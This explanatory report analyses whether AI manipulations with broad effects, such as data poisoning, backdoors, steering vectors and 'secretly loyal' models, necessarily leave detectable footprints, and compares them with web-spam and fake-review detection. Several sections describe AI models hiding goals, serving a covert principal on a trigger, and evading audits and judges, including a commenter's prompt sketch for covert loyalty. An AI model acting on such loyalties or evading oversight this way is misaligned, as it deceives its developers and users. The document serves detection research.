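# Must manipulations with broad behavioral effects leave broad detectable footprints?

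## The argument and the background it needs

An AI system's behavior depends on the text or images it receives, the data its developers trained it with, and the numbers that training produced. A manipulation is a deliberate change to any of these that alters what the system does. Some manipulations affect a single behavior, such as the answer to one question, while others affect behavior across many unrelated subjects. According to a common argument in AI security, steering many behaviors requires changing so much that somebody will notice. This report examines how far that is true.

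Fake reviews in online shopping are a familiar example. A seller who wants one kettle to rank higher in a shop's listings needs perhaps a dozen fake five-star reviews, while a brand that wants its goods to rank first in every department needs thousands. Each review has an account, a date and a writing style. An analyst who knows what an ordinary month of reviews looks like therefore has a fair chance of noticing thousands of fake ones, but may well miss the dozen for the kettle.

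Spelled out for AI systems, the reasoning has three premises:

1. Changing many behaviors requires altering much of what produces them.
2. A wide alteration departs measurably from normal.
3. Someone has the reference, the access and the test to notice.

Therefore, somebody finds broad manipulations.

Evidence for one of these premises is rarely evidence for another. Premise 1 is about mechanism. A bribed employee at the shop would make it false, because she could lift a brand in every department by editing one line of the ranking formula, without any fake reviews. Premise 2 is about statistics. Thousands of reviews are a lot for a seller to buy, but they may still be too few to detect among a large shop's millions. Premise 3 is about people and institutions. The shop may keep no record of ordinary months, or the analyst may not be allowed to see where accounts log in from.

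A manipulation's breadth of effect is the share of ordinary inputs, and the range of unrelated subjects, on which it changes behavior. Its footprint is any measurable difference it leaves in data, in the system's internal numbers, in behavior or in patterns of accounts and links. A reference is whatever the investigator compares a suspect system with, such as a clean model, a clean dataset or a record of normal behavior. The argument moves from breadth of effect to size of alteration to ease of detection as if they were one quantity, but the example of the bribed employee shows that they can vary separately.

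It also matters how often each premise holds. If each holds in four out of five cases where the earlier ones do, then all three hold in about half of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so discovery is far from guaranteed. The real rate of discovery could be higher, because an accomplice may confess or an investigator may get lucky, but the premises give no reason to count on that.

The argument usually comes with a second claim, that narrow manipulations can stay hidden. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the argument's three premises. In a shop whose fraud team catches every fake review, all three premises can be true while the second claim is false. That claim also requires that a narrow change in behavior needs only a small alteration, and that small alterations either fall within normal variation or escape the tests people actually run. Neither is safe to assume. For example,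 a dozen glowing reviews posted from one address in one evening are a small alteration, but they are easy to spot.

### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. The weights start out random, so the output is random too. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, calculates which direction to change each weight to make those tokens more likely, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. After enough steps, the model can write grammatical text, reproduce many facts, and continue a passage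 in the style of many different kinds of internet writers.

Nobody writes a rule for any particular behavior during training. A model's tendency to describe some country warmly or coldly, for example, comes from a huge number of documents. Premise 1 is appealing largely because it seems natural that shifting the tendency should take a huge number too.

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers get it to do both by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, such as a set of example conversations. Much of fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as pretraining. Some of it is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tendencies led to high-scoring outputs. Fine-tuning already poses a problem for premise 1, because it uses a dataset that is tiny compared with the pretraining text, yet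 makes the model act as an assistant in nearly every conversation.

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but it doesn't have to. The weights are stored in large tables, and an engineer can leave a table W unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. The adapter consists of two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter has a B of 4,096 by 8 and an A of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the table's output. An adapter is therefore a small file and limited in what it can do, but it can act on every input that passes through the table.

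An operator can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. As the model processes a text, each layer of the formula turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from one text to the next, whereas the weights stay the same. Researchers have found that certain directions among the activations are associated with recognizable properties of the output, such as its tone. A steering vector, v, is a fixed list of numbers that points in such a direction. The operator multiplies it by α, which sets the strength of the effect, and adds the result to the activations h at some layer, so the model continues its computation with h + αv instead of h.

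### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples in order to change the trained model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. The distinction matters for premise 3 because a developer who trained on poisoned data has the data and can search it, while someone who downloaded a poisoned model may have only the weights.

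A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only under a particular condition, called its trigger. Fendley and colleagues recount that early attacks on language models used odd strings such as "cf" as triggers. Later attackers used subtler triggers, including the grammatical structure of a sentence. An attacker can also make the behavior appear on a whole class of ordinary inputs, such as every text about a political issue, without any special signal. The attacker normally wants the model to perform as well as a clean one on all other inputs, to avoid raising suspicion.

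A backdoor triggered by a secret string thus has almost no breadth of effect, because ordinary users never type the string. But it can have enormous reach, meaning the set of inputs on which the manipulator could change behavior by using the secret. The trigger "cf", for example, can be added to the end of any sentence. Whether such a backdoor counts as broad depends on whether "broad" refers to effect or reach, and people who make the argument seldom specify.

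### Who argues this way

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) already contrasts conspicuous and inconspicuous manipulation in image classifiers. It distinguishes backdoors from older poisoning attacks that aimed to lower a classifier's general accuracy. A routine test reveals a drop in accuracy, but a backdoored network classifies ordinary images correctly, so the corruption can be hard to detect, as the paper observes. This is a simple case of the argument and its companion claim, with expected accuracy as the reference.

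Their main finding, though, was that the backdoors they tested left a statistical trace in the networks' internal representations of the training images. They described such traces as "a certain barrier in the design of backdoor attacks". So a manipulation with next to no effect on ordinary inputs still left a footprint that an investigator could detect, given the training data and knowledge of where to look. This supports the general idea that manipulations leave traces, but not the idea that broad ones leave more.

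AI companies reason similarly about goals that nobody planted on purpose. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that its earlier models had been used so widely that warning signs would probably have appeared if any of them had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals (goals at odds with what its developers intended). Anthropic also expected narrowly targeted bad behaviors, such as backdoors from data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch".

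This version doesn't depend on premise 1, because many observers see behavior that shows up everywhere, however much data or however many weights lie behind it. Its weakness is that a model could have a broad goal and refrain from acting on it for months to avoid exposure, leaving little behavior to observe. Anthropic grants that this is possible but considers it very unlikely, at the capability level of the time, without intermediate failures that would have served as a warning. The company also concedes that it can't definitively rule out sabotage of training, and that the reasoning doesn't extend to all future models because it relies on experience with a similar predecessor.

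The company does offer some evidence for premise 1. Its researchers have deliberately tried to produce misaligned models for study, and small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. To instill one coherent hidden objective, they used heavy-handed training, then needed another round of intensive adversarial training to stop the model from readily revealing it. But most of those models were less capable than Opus 4.6, and failing to find a small change that works is much weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

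In another variant, the breadth is accidental. This variant concerns secretly loyal AI, a model that covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an attacker who wants a model to favor the North Korean government's view, but only in conversations about Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions. Training might overshoot and produce a model that favors authoritarian regimes everywhere, which would expose the manipulation. The essay acknowledges that there is little evidence that such spillover hinders attackers, and cites two experiments in which planted loyalties behaved as intended.

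### The case from secret loyalties

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (Kwon, 2026), also on LessWrong, defends premise 1 more fully. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response in advance, whereas with a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies a general goal and the model works out what would serve it in each situation.

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Kwon expects that planting loyalty to a principal would take more, because the model has to represent the principal, connect the principal's interests with very different settings, and carry the goal over to situations that the poisoned examples never covered. More poisoned examples would give a filter more chances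 to catch one.

If a filter flags each poisoned document independently with probability p, it flags at least one of n documents with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, the chance is 22 percent for 250 documents and more than 99 percent for 5,000. But if the poison looks just like ordinary text, the filter flags it no more often than it flags clean documents, so its flags are not evidence of poisoning, however many documents the attacker adds.

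Kwon also has an argument about p. Data that could instill a catastrophic loyalty would have to identify the principal and present its interests favorably. It might also need examples of when to act on the loyalty and when to hide it, of passing it on to successor models, and even of seizing power. Such material should look more suspicious than an arbitrary trigger string. Kwon puts less weight on this argument than on the claim about quantity. That seems right, because in one experiment fondness for the United Kingdom passed from one model to another through training data from which researchers had removed every overt reference to the country. Naming the UK as a favorite country is very different from scheming on its behalf, though, and Kwon regards it as an open question whether the same method could produce a model that schemes.

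Some of Kwon's other points are harder to reconcile with the argument. A footnote points out that developers shape models partly through written directives, such as system prompts and the "constitutions" that some use in training. An attacker who tampered with those might get a general loyalty without solving the data problem, as with the bribed employee. Kwon also argues that breadth can remove a footprint. Neural Cleanse, a detection method for classifiers, looks for the smallest change that would push inputs into a given category, because an unusually small one suggests a planted trigger. If a model acts on its own assessment of a situation, it has no fixed trigger, and there may be no unusually small change to find.

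Kwon expects other traces instead. A loyal model might have to evaluate its opportunities to act on many inputs, including those where it ends up doing nothing, and defenders can list plausible principals and test for loyalty to each. How well this makes up for the missing trace depends on methods for reading a model's internal deliberation that Kwon calls somewhat aspirational.

A follow-up by Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, distinguishes two kinds of breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates, and action breadth is the range of things the model may then do. A model could have very narrow activation breadth and very wide action breadth if it waited for a single password and then used its own judgment about everything. The paper repeats the companion claim with a suitable hedge, that narrow loyalties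 that work through a trigger "may leave a less detectable footprint" for tools that examine a model's internals.

In a comment on Kwon's original post, a reader whom Kwon addresses as Roger disputed the claim that a loyalty needs more data. Roger proposed taking a model with no extra training and telling it in the prompt that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, and that any unexpected mention of bluebells is a signal from its handler. The model would need no further instruction, on this argument, because it already knows what the party is, what its goals are and how a covert loyalist behaves. Capable models know similar things about many other organizations, so finding this knowledge in a model would not reveal the loyalty. The attacker might have to supply more information only if the principal were obscure or invented, such as Roger's example of a pipefitters' union in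 North Birmingham. Roger also cited an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on harmless-looking biographical details about Hitler that never included his name, and then took on his persona only when a formatting cue was present.

Kwon withdrew the wording but kept the conclusion. Kwon agreed that the knowledge doesn't need to be trained in, but argued that the disposition does. A prompt can tell the model what to do, whereas poisoned data has to get it to pursue someone's interests in situations unlike the examples, which could take many more examples even if nobody were looking for them. Kwon added that playing a famous figure on cue is different from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf. Roger still disagreed, arguing that pretraining text is full of people, such as advertisers and propagandists, who push an agenda while trying not to be obvious about it. Roger therefore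 thought that the model has probably already learned how to favor someone covertly, and that a little fine-tuning should be enough to tie that behavior to a cue.

The argument depends on whether poisoned data has to build the disposition or only select one that pretraining has already built. If the data has to build it, premise 1 is fairly plausible. If the data only selects it, the amount an attacker needs may have little to do with how many behaviors change. Roger's bluebell prompt is good evidence that the parts of the disposition already exist, and it undercuts Kwon's original reason for expecting a large dataset. But it is no evidence about how few examples would put those parts together. Neither Roger nor Kwon claimed to know that number, and Roger suggested running the training to find out.

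## How to measure breadth and detectability

Three quantities measure the breadth of a manipulation's effects: the share of ordinary inputs it affects, p; the number of unrelated subjects those inputs come from; and the size of the change on each affected input, such as how much more likely the model becomes to recommend a certain brand.

These numbers can vary independently. Suppose cooking makes up 1 percent of a model's traffic, and the model now recommends one brand of pan in every answer about cooking. Its p is 1 percent. A model that recommends the pan in one answer in a hundred on every subject has the same p, and questions drawn at random from the traffic would expose either model equally quickly. But an auditor whose fixed set of questions includes none about cooking will never find the cooking change, however large the set. Breadth helps the defender in this respect, because any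 large set will probably reveal the change that is spread across all subjects.

None of these numbers measures reach, which can be enormous for a backdoor whose p is close to zero. They also don't measure the size of the alteration, since a small one can have a wide effect. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy to several Claude models' system prompts, the text a model reads before the user's message. Together with other prompt changes, that instruction made the models worse at coding, and the company withdrew it four days later.

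### Rare changes

Imagine an auditor who draws n inputs at random from ordinary traffic and recognizes every affected answer on sight. Each draw misses the affected inputs with probability 1 − p, so the chance of at least one hit has the same form as the earlier chance that a filter flags a poisoned document:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. The auditor needs 299 tests if p is 1 percent and about three million if p is one in a million.

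By the same arithmetic, if n tests find nothing, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, because the drug may still cause them. After 3,000 clean answers, a model's p could still be as high as one in a thousand. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce 10,000 affected ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this mismatch of scale between testing and deployment as a fundamental problem for evaluations.

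An auditor can estimate the rate of a rare behavior with fewer samples than plain random sampling needs. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then reweights those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. With 500 samples it can estimate rates of around one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would need about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of including even one harmful answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead repeatedly shift sampling toward half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the bad outcome. Both methods require the auditor to specify the bad outcome in advance. The steering method also estimates the risk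 for a given question, so it is little help if the behavior depends on a secret trigger that nobody thinks to include.

Detection also depends on whether the auditor recognizes an affected answer. If the auditor recognizes only a share s of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n, and the number of tests needed grows by a factor of about 1/s. A low s can matter more than a low p. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs in 2025 affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and still went undetected for weeks. With perfect recognition, 18 random requests at the peak would have given a 95 percent chance of catching one. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Anthropic: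 A postmortem of three recent issues*.

### Slight changes

A change that affects every input can still be hard to find if it is small each time. Suppose a clean model favors one side of some dispute in 50 percent of its answers, and an altered model does so in 60 percent. No single answer looks odd, so the auditor has to compare rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the sample size that such comparisons need. When each model answers its own random set of questions, the formula comes to

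n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / δ².

Here n is the number of answers from each model, and δ is the difference between the two rates. Each v is the variance of a single answer. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate r, that variance is r(1 − r), or about 0.25 when r is near one half. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

Telling 50 percent from 60 percent takes about 390 answers per model. Telling 50 percent from 51 percent takes about 39,000, because detecting a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many answers.

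Two manipulations can each change one answer in a hundred and still differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Suppose one makes the model praise a terrorist group in 1 percent of answers, which the clean model never does, and the other makes it favor one of two mainstream parties in 51 percent of answers instead of 50. The auditor needs 299 answers to have a good chance of catching the praise, and about 39,000 from each model to catch the party bias. The party bias is harder to detect because the clean model already favors that party in half its answers. This is a problem for premise 2, because how far a broad change departs from normal behavior depends on how much normal behavior varies.

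The number of questions needed also depends on how the test is designed. If both models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together. In one of Miller's worked examples, this cuts the variance of the difference between their scores, and so the number of questions needed, by a third. But questions that come in related groups provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. The test would need roughly nine times as many questions to be as precise as it seemed.

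In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how small a behavioral shift a modest test can detect. Kaplan gave two small open models 30 questions, each in six wordings, to see whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. For the test to catch a shift between two versions of a model 80 percent of the time, the shift had to be at least 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on how much the model's answers varied. Halving that minimum would take four times as many questions. In a preliminary run, two of seven traits shifted clearly while the overall score across all seven didn't move. An auditor who looks only at an average can therefore miss a large change in a few traits.

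### What the auditor has to work with

So far the auditor has had only a model's answers and perhaps a clean model to compare them with. A better reference can allow detection with far fewer queries. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model at its least random setting normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a minute change to the weights tends to break the tie. Their method records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later submits each prompt three more times and looks for a difference.

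This method would score a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time, and 87 percent of the time when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about $2 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Checks on 53 commercial services over 23 days found eight lasting changes, and a provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of them. If a service also reveals the probabilities behind each token, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning from one token of output per request.

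With such a record, premise 2 is true of nearly any change to the weights, whether its effects are broad or narrow. But the auditor learns only that the model has changed, and providers often change their models for innocent reasons. If the record begins after the manipulation, it covers only the manipulated model, so the auditor has no unmanipulated version to compare against.

An auditor with wider access can use other methods. One who has the weights and a trusted clean copy can compare the files, and one who has the training data can search it for planted examples. Even a company's own engineers can have limited access. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy controls limited when its engineers could read users' conversations, which slowed the investigation.

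A model's activations can also reveal changes that its answers don't. Kaplan took a model that can reason before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, which is the default, the model's answers about resources and access were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, so an auditor who tested only that setting would have passed it. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often, and its activations had shifted too.

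Computing power also limits what an auditor can detect. Suppose a trigger consists of three consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^15 possible triggers, and an auditor who tried a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. The behavior is observable in principle, but finding it by brute force is impractical.

### False alarms and base rates

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of altered models and 1 percent of clean ones, and one model in 10,000 is altered. Among a million models, 100 are altered and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9 percent, are correct.

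A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, both tests flag 81 altered models and about 100 clean ones, so about 45 percent of the remaining alarms are right. But a harmless quirk that sets off one test may well set off the other. The base rate depends on which models the auditor examines. A model from an anonymous uploader, or one that an employee with a grudge had access to, is much more likely to have been altered than a model picked at random.

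### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how much it helps to know which kind of manipulation to look for. They defined ten categories of "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas in a model's output, such as commercial promotion, emotional manipulation and deliberate vagueness. They set up two small models to show each behavior on certain topics and answer normally otherwise. In one setup, the model promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars. They collected about 4,000 answers, half of them manipulative.

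Eleven larger language models judged one question and answer at a time. Sometimes the prompt described the category to look for, and sometimes it only asked the judge to spot manipulation. Three judges also did the task with descriptions of all ten categories at once. The table gives average rates for four judges, with false alarms before the slash and missed manipulations after it.

| Judge | Told the category | Told all ten categories | Told no category |
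|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 12% | 29% / 9% | 19% / 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% / 18% | 21% / 18% | 10% / 27% |
| o3 | 10% / 22% | 13% / 33% | 3% / 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% / 7% | not tested | 66% / 2% |

When not told which category of manipulation to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the innocent ones. Reasoning models and newer models were not reliably better. These figures are averages, and error rates varied widely between categories. GPT-4.1 missed 23 percent of deliberately vague answers when told to look for vagueness and 96 percent when not. For commercial promotion, it missed more when told what to look for (32 percent) than when not (under 4 percent), but without the instruction its false alarms rose from 13 to 32 percent.

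Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because an answer can contain a kind of manipulation the researchers didn't plant, but that can't explain the misses. The paper also shows that precision falls sharply as manipulation becomes rarer. If one answer in a thousand were manipulative, fewer than 1 percent of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct, given its average error rates for a known category.

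Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case for detection, since the manipulations were overt and each took place in a single exchange. This seems right for judging one answer at a time, but an auditor who suspects a broad manipulation can pool many answers, which the paper leaves to future work. Pooling makes even a poor judge useful when manipulative answers are common. If every answer about cars is manipulative, o3 without a category would flag about 48 percent of them, against 3 percent from a clean model, and a few dozen answers would be enough to show the difference. If only 1 percent of answers are manipulative, GPT-4.1 with the right category would flag 10.8 percent instead of 10 percent, and by Miller's formula the auditor would need about 24,000 answers from each model. Breadth therefore helps an auditor who has a clean model for comparison and compares rates subject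 by subject.

### Three hard cases

A slight political slant in every answer has a p of 100 percent and covers every subject, so it is as broad as a manipulation can be, but the change in each answer is tiny. If it moves the model from favoring a party 50 percent of the time to 51 percent, about 100,000 of every ten million politically relevant answers come out differently. The auditor needs those 39,000 answers per model to detect the shift, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Averaging activations over many inputs may reveal such a constant shift with less effort. The auditor also needs a clean version of the same model, because there is no agreed neutral point and other companies' models have leanings of their own.

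By contrast, a severe fault triggered by one rare phrase is hard to find by random testing, although a single affected answer might be enough to reveal it. If one input in a million contains the phrase, p is one in a million and random testing takes about three million attempts. The fault's reach depends on the phrase. If the phrase is the name of an obscure chemical and affects only questions about that chemical, the fault is narrow in every sense. If the manipulator can add the phrase to any request, the fault can affect any request, and an auditor who measured only breadth of effect would badly underestimate the danger.

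Everyone can also see a change without anyone recognizing it as planted. No clear public example of this exists, but an accident at OpenAI shows how it could happen. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff measured the rise, but it didn't look especially alarming. They found the first link to a cause, an optional "Nerdy" personality, only months later, after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which makes goblins nearly 80 times as common in its responses as in the rest. A reward signal in the personality's training had accidentally favored creature metaphors, and a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes.

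The goblins were obvious without a search, and the company had the old models, the training data and the traffic, but it still took months to trace them to their source. If an employee had biased the reward signal on purpose, the word counts would have been the same, and the investigators would also have had to work out that the change was deliberate.

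## Spam and fake accounts: when influence has to be counted

The argument is strongest for search engines and online shops, which were fighting large-scale manipulation long before chatbots existed. A page's search rank or a product's score combines many links or votes, most of which have little effect. Changing one score a lot therefore takes many links or votes, and changing many scores takes many more.

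### Link farms

PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, makes this easy to calculate. A page p has the score

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The sum covers every page q that links to p. ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. With that value, every page starts with a small fixed score and passes on 85 percent of its total score, split equally among the pages it links to.

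Suppose a spammer creates a page that nobody links to. Its score is 0.15/N. If its only link points to an online pharmacy, it adds 0.85 × 0.15/N, or 0.1275/N, to the pharmacy's score. A thousand such pages add 127.5/N. Giving 50 pharmacies the same boost takes 50,000 pages, because a page that links to several pharmacies splits its contribution among them. Premise 1 therefore follows from the arithmetic when a spammer has only new pages.

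A person can often recognize such a farm at a glance, for example when thousands of web addresses about camera cases all lead to the same machine, but nobody can inspect the whole web. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) extended a small number of human judgments to millions of sites by relying on the fact that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Spammers can link to any site, but they have trouble getting reputable sites to link back.

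TrustRank first runs PageRank with every link reversed to find sites from which a visitor can reach much of the web. An expert inspects the top candidates and keeps the reputable ones as seeds. The program then runs PageRank in the normal direction, but gives the fixed part of the score only to the seeds. Trust passes from the seeds along links, shrinking by 15 percent at each step and splitting wherever a page has several links. A spam farm can have a million pages linking to one another and still receive no trust, because trust can enter only through a link from outside.

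The researchers tested this on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They inspected 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as seeds, each controlled by an identifiable institution such as a university, government body or company. One of them classified a separate sample by hand, which yielded 748 usable sites, 135 of them spam. To compare the two methods, they sorted all the sites into 20 groups by each method's score. Spam made up almost 20 percent of the second-highest PageRank group, but the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none.

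Further down, the method did much worse. In the top ten TrustRank groups, 14 percent of the sampled sites were spam, compared with 18 percent of the whole sample, and those groups left out 45 percent of the good sites. TrustRank also couldn't separate good sites from bad ones among the 13 million that no other site linked to. A lack of trust is weak evidence of manipulation, since new honest sites also lack it.

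In 2006, Gyöngyi and several co-authors addressed part of this problem by estimating each page's spam mass. They compared a page's ordinary PageRank, r, with the part of it that comes from trusted pages, r′. The page's relative spam mass is (r − r′)/r, the share of its rank that trusted pages don't account for. Suppose a library site and a pharmacy site both have a scaled PageRank of 100. If trusted pages account for 70 of the library's points and 2 of the pharmacy's, their relative masses are 0.30 and 0.98. The new honest site may also have a relative mass close to 1, but its PageRank is very low, so an investigator can ignore it and look only at pages where both values are high.

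Here a larger benefit leaves more evidence, as the argument requires. The more rank a spammer gains from a link farm, the more rank the spammer has that doesn't come from trusted pages. But the calculation depends heavily on which pages are trusted. If they leave out most of one country's web, popular honest sites in that country will look like spam.

### Groups of fake accounts

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, developed a method for finding fake reviewers and followers without any list of trusted accounts. It treats a shop as a network, with accounts on one side, products on the other and a link for every review. It then looks for a group of accounts and products with unusually many links between them. The score of a group S is

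g(S) = f(S)/|S|,

where |S| is the number of accounts and products in the group and f(S) is the total suspicion inside it. In the simplest version, f(S) is just the number of reviews that accounts in the group have written about products in the group. An investigator can also add points for an account or review that looks suspicious for other reasons.

Suppose 100 accounts each review the same 50 products. The group has 5,000 reviews and 150 members, counting both accounts and products, so its score is 5,000/150, or about 33. If each account had reviewed only one of the products, the score would be 100/150, or 0.67. If the seller had instead bought 5,000 accounts and used each once, the score would be 5,000/5,050, or 0.99. The paper's whole Amazon dataset has about the same score, with roughly 28,000 reviews of 4,000 products by 24,000 users.

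The group of 100 accounts stands out because it reuses its accounts. A manipulator who wants to promote many products has to either spend money on many more accounts or make each account do more, which produces a dense group.

Even a small shop has far too many possible groups to score one by one, so FRAUDAR uses a greedy search. It starts with all the accounts and products and removes whichever one contributes the least suspicion. It repeats this until nothing is left, calculating the score at every step, and returns the set that scored highest. It removes ordinary customers with two or three reviews early. Once only the 150 members of the fraudulent group remain, removing another account lowers the score from 33.3 to 33.2, so the search returns the whole group.

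The search can miss the densest group, but Hooi and colleagues proved that its result always scores at least half as high as the best possible. If the best score is g*, every member of the best group must contribute at least g*, since dropping a member who contributed less would raise the average. Just before the search removes the first of these members, everyone still present must also contribute at least g*, because the search always removes the smallest contributor. Each review counts toward two members, its author and its product, so the set's score at that moment is at least g*/2.

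Fraudsters often try to look normal by reviewing products that nobody paid them to promote. If each of the 100 accounts adds 200 honest-looking reviews of popular products, only a fifth of its activity is fraudulent, and a check on individual accounts may well miss it. But the group of 100 accounts and 50 products still has 5,000 fraudulent reviews among 150 members, so its score stays at 33. The same is true if the fraudsters hijack real customers' accounts, which come with years of genuine reviews.

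The full method gives each review of a product with d reviews a weight of 1/log(d + 5), so reviews of popular products, which naturally attract more of them, count for less. The extra reviews don't change these weights for the paid products, so they still can't lower the group's score. Hooi and colleagues point out that weighting reviews by how active their authors are would generally remove this protection, since a fake account could reduce the weight of its own fake reviews by writing more.

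The guarantee also limits how much fraud can stay hidden. Suppose the search returns a group that turns out to be innocent and has a weighted score of g. Then no group in the data scores above 2g, and m fake accounts promoting n products can have written at most

2(m + n) × g × log(m/λ + 5)

fake reviews. Here λ is the minimum share of each promoted product's reviews that are fake. Hooi and colleagues assume that this share is substantial, since a seller who pays for reviews wants enough of them to matter. With 100 accounts, 50 products, λ of one half and g of 1, the limit is about 1,600 reviews. The accounts could then cover 16 of the 50 products each, on average, but not all 50. Apart from the logarithm, the limit grows in proportion to the size of the group, so ten times as many hidden reviews would take a group nearly ten times as large.

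The limit depends on how honest customers behave. In TripAdvisor data, 50 fake accounts promoting 100 products could be sure of staying below the limit only if they wrote fewer than about 100 reviews in total. The limits were looser for Amazon, because fraud is hard to detect when it is much less dense than the densest honest groups. Premise 2 therefore holds here only above a threshold that depends on normal behavior.

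To test FRAUDAR, Hooi and colleagues planted fake groups of 200 accounts and 200 products in a sample of Amazon data. Once each fake account reviewed about eight of the products, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 on a measure that combines the share of fakes it found with the share of its flags that were correct (1 is perfect). It did so with no camouflage, with two kinds of camouflage and with hijacked accounts. A competing method reached 0.9 only for denser groups with no camouflage.

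They then ran FRAUDAR on a July 2009 snapshot of Twitter, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts that they followed. The followers had made 68 percent of all possible follows to those accounts, so each followed more than 2,900 of them on average, while the average Twitter user followed about 35 accounts in total. To check whether this was fraud, the researchers examined 125 accounts from each side of the group and two comparison groups of 100 accounts each. The labelers didn't know where each account came from.

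| Accounts | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the dense group | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Other accounts with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Other accounts chosen at random | 12% |

Forty-one percent of the followers and 26 percent of the accounts they followed had posted advertisements for one of two follower-buying services, but almost nobody in the comparison groups had. So bought follows very probably created the group, although many of its members may have been innocent.

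Those advertisements were still online seven years after the snapshot. Around 12 million follows concentrated in one small group is a very large footprint, and Twitter had the data all along, yet many of the accounts were still active. Premise 3 apparently failed here, even though premises 1 and 2 held.

### When a few sources are enough

Counting links works better than reading reviews, because spammers can get past many text-based filters with small changes in wording. But counting also has a weakness, because some sources have much more influence than others. Suppose a popular site has a PageRank of 10,000/N and ten links. By the formula above, each link passes on 850/N, as much as 6,700 new spam pages would, so a spammer who gets one of those links doesn't need a link farm.

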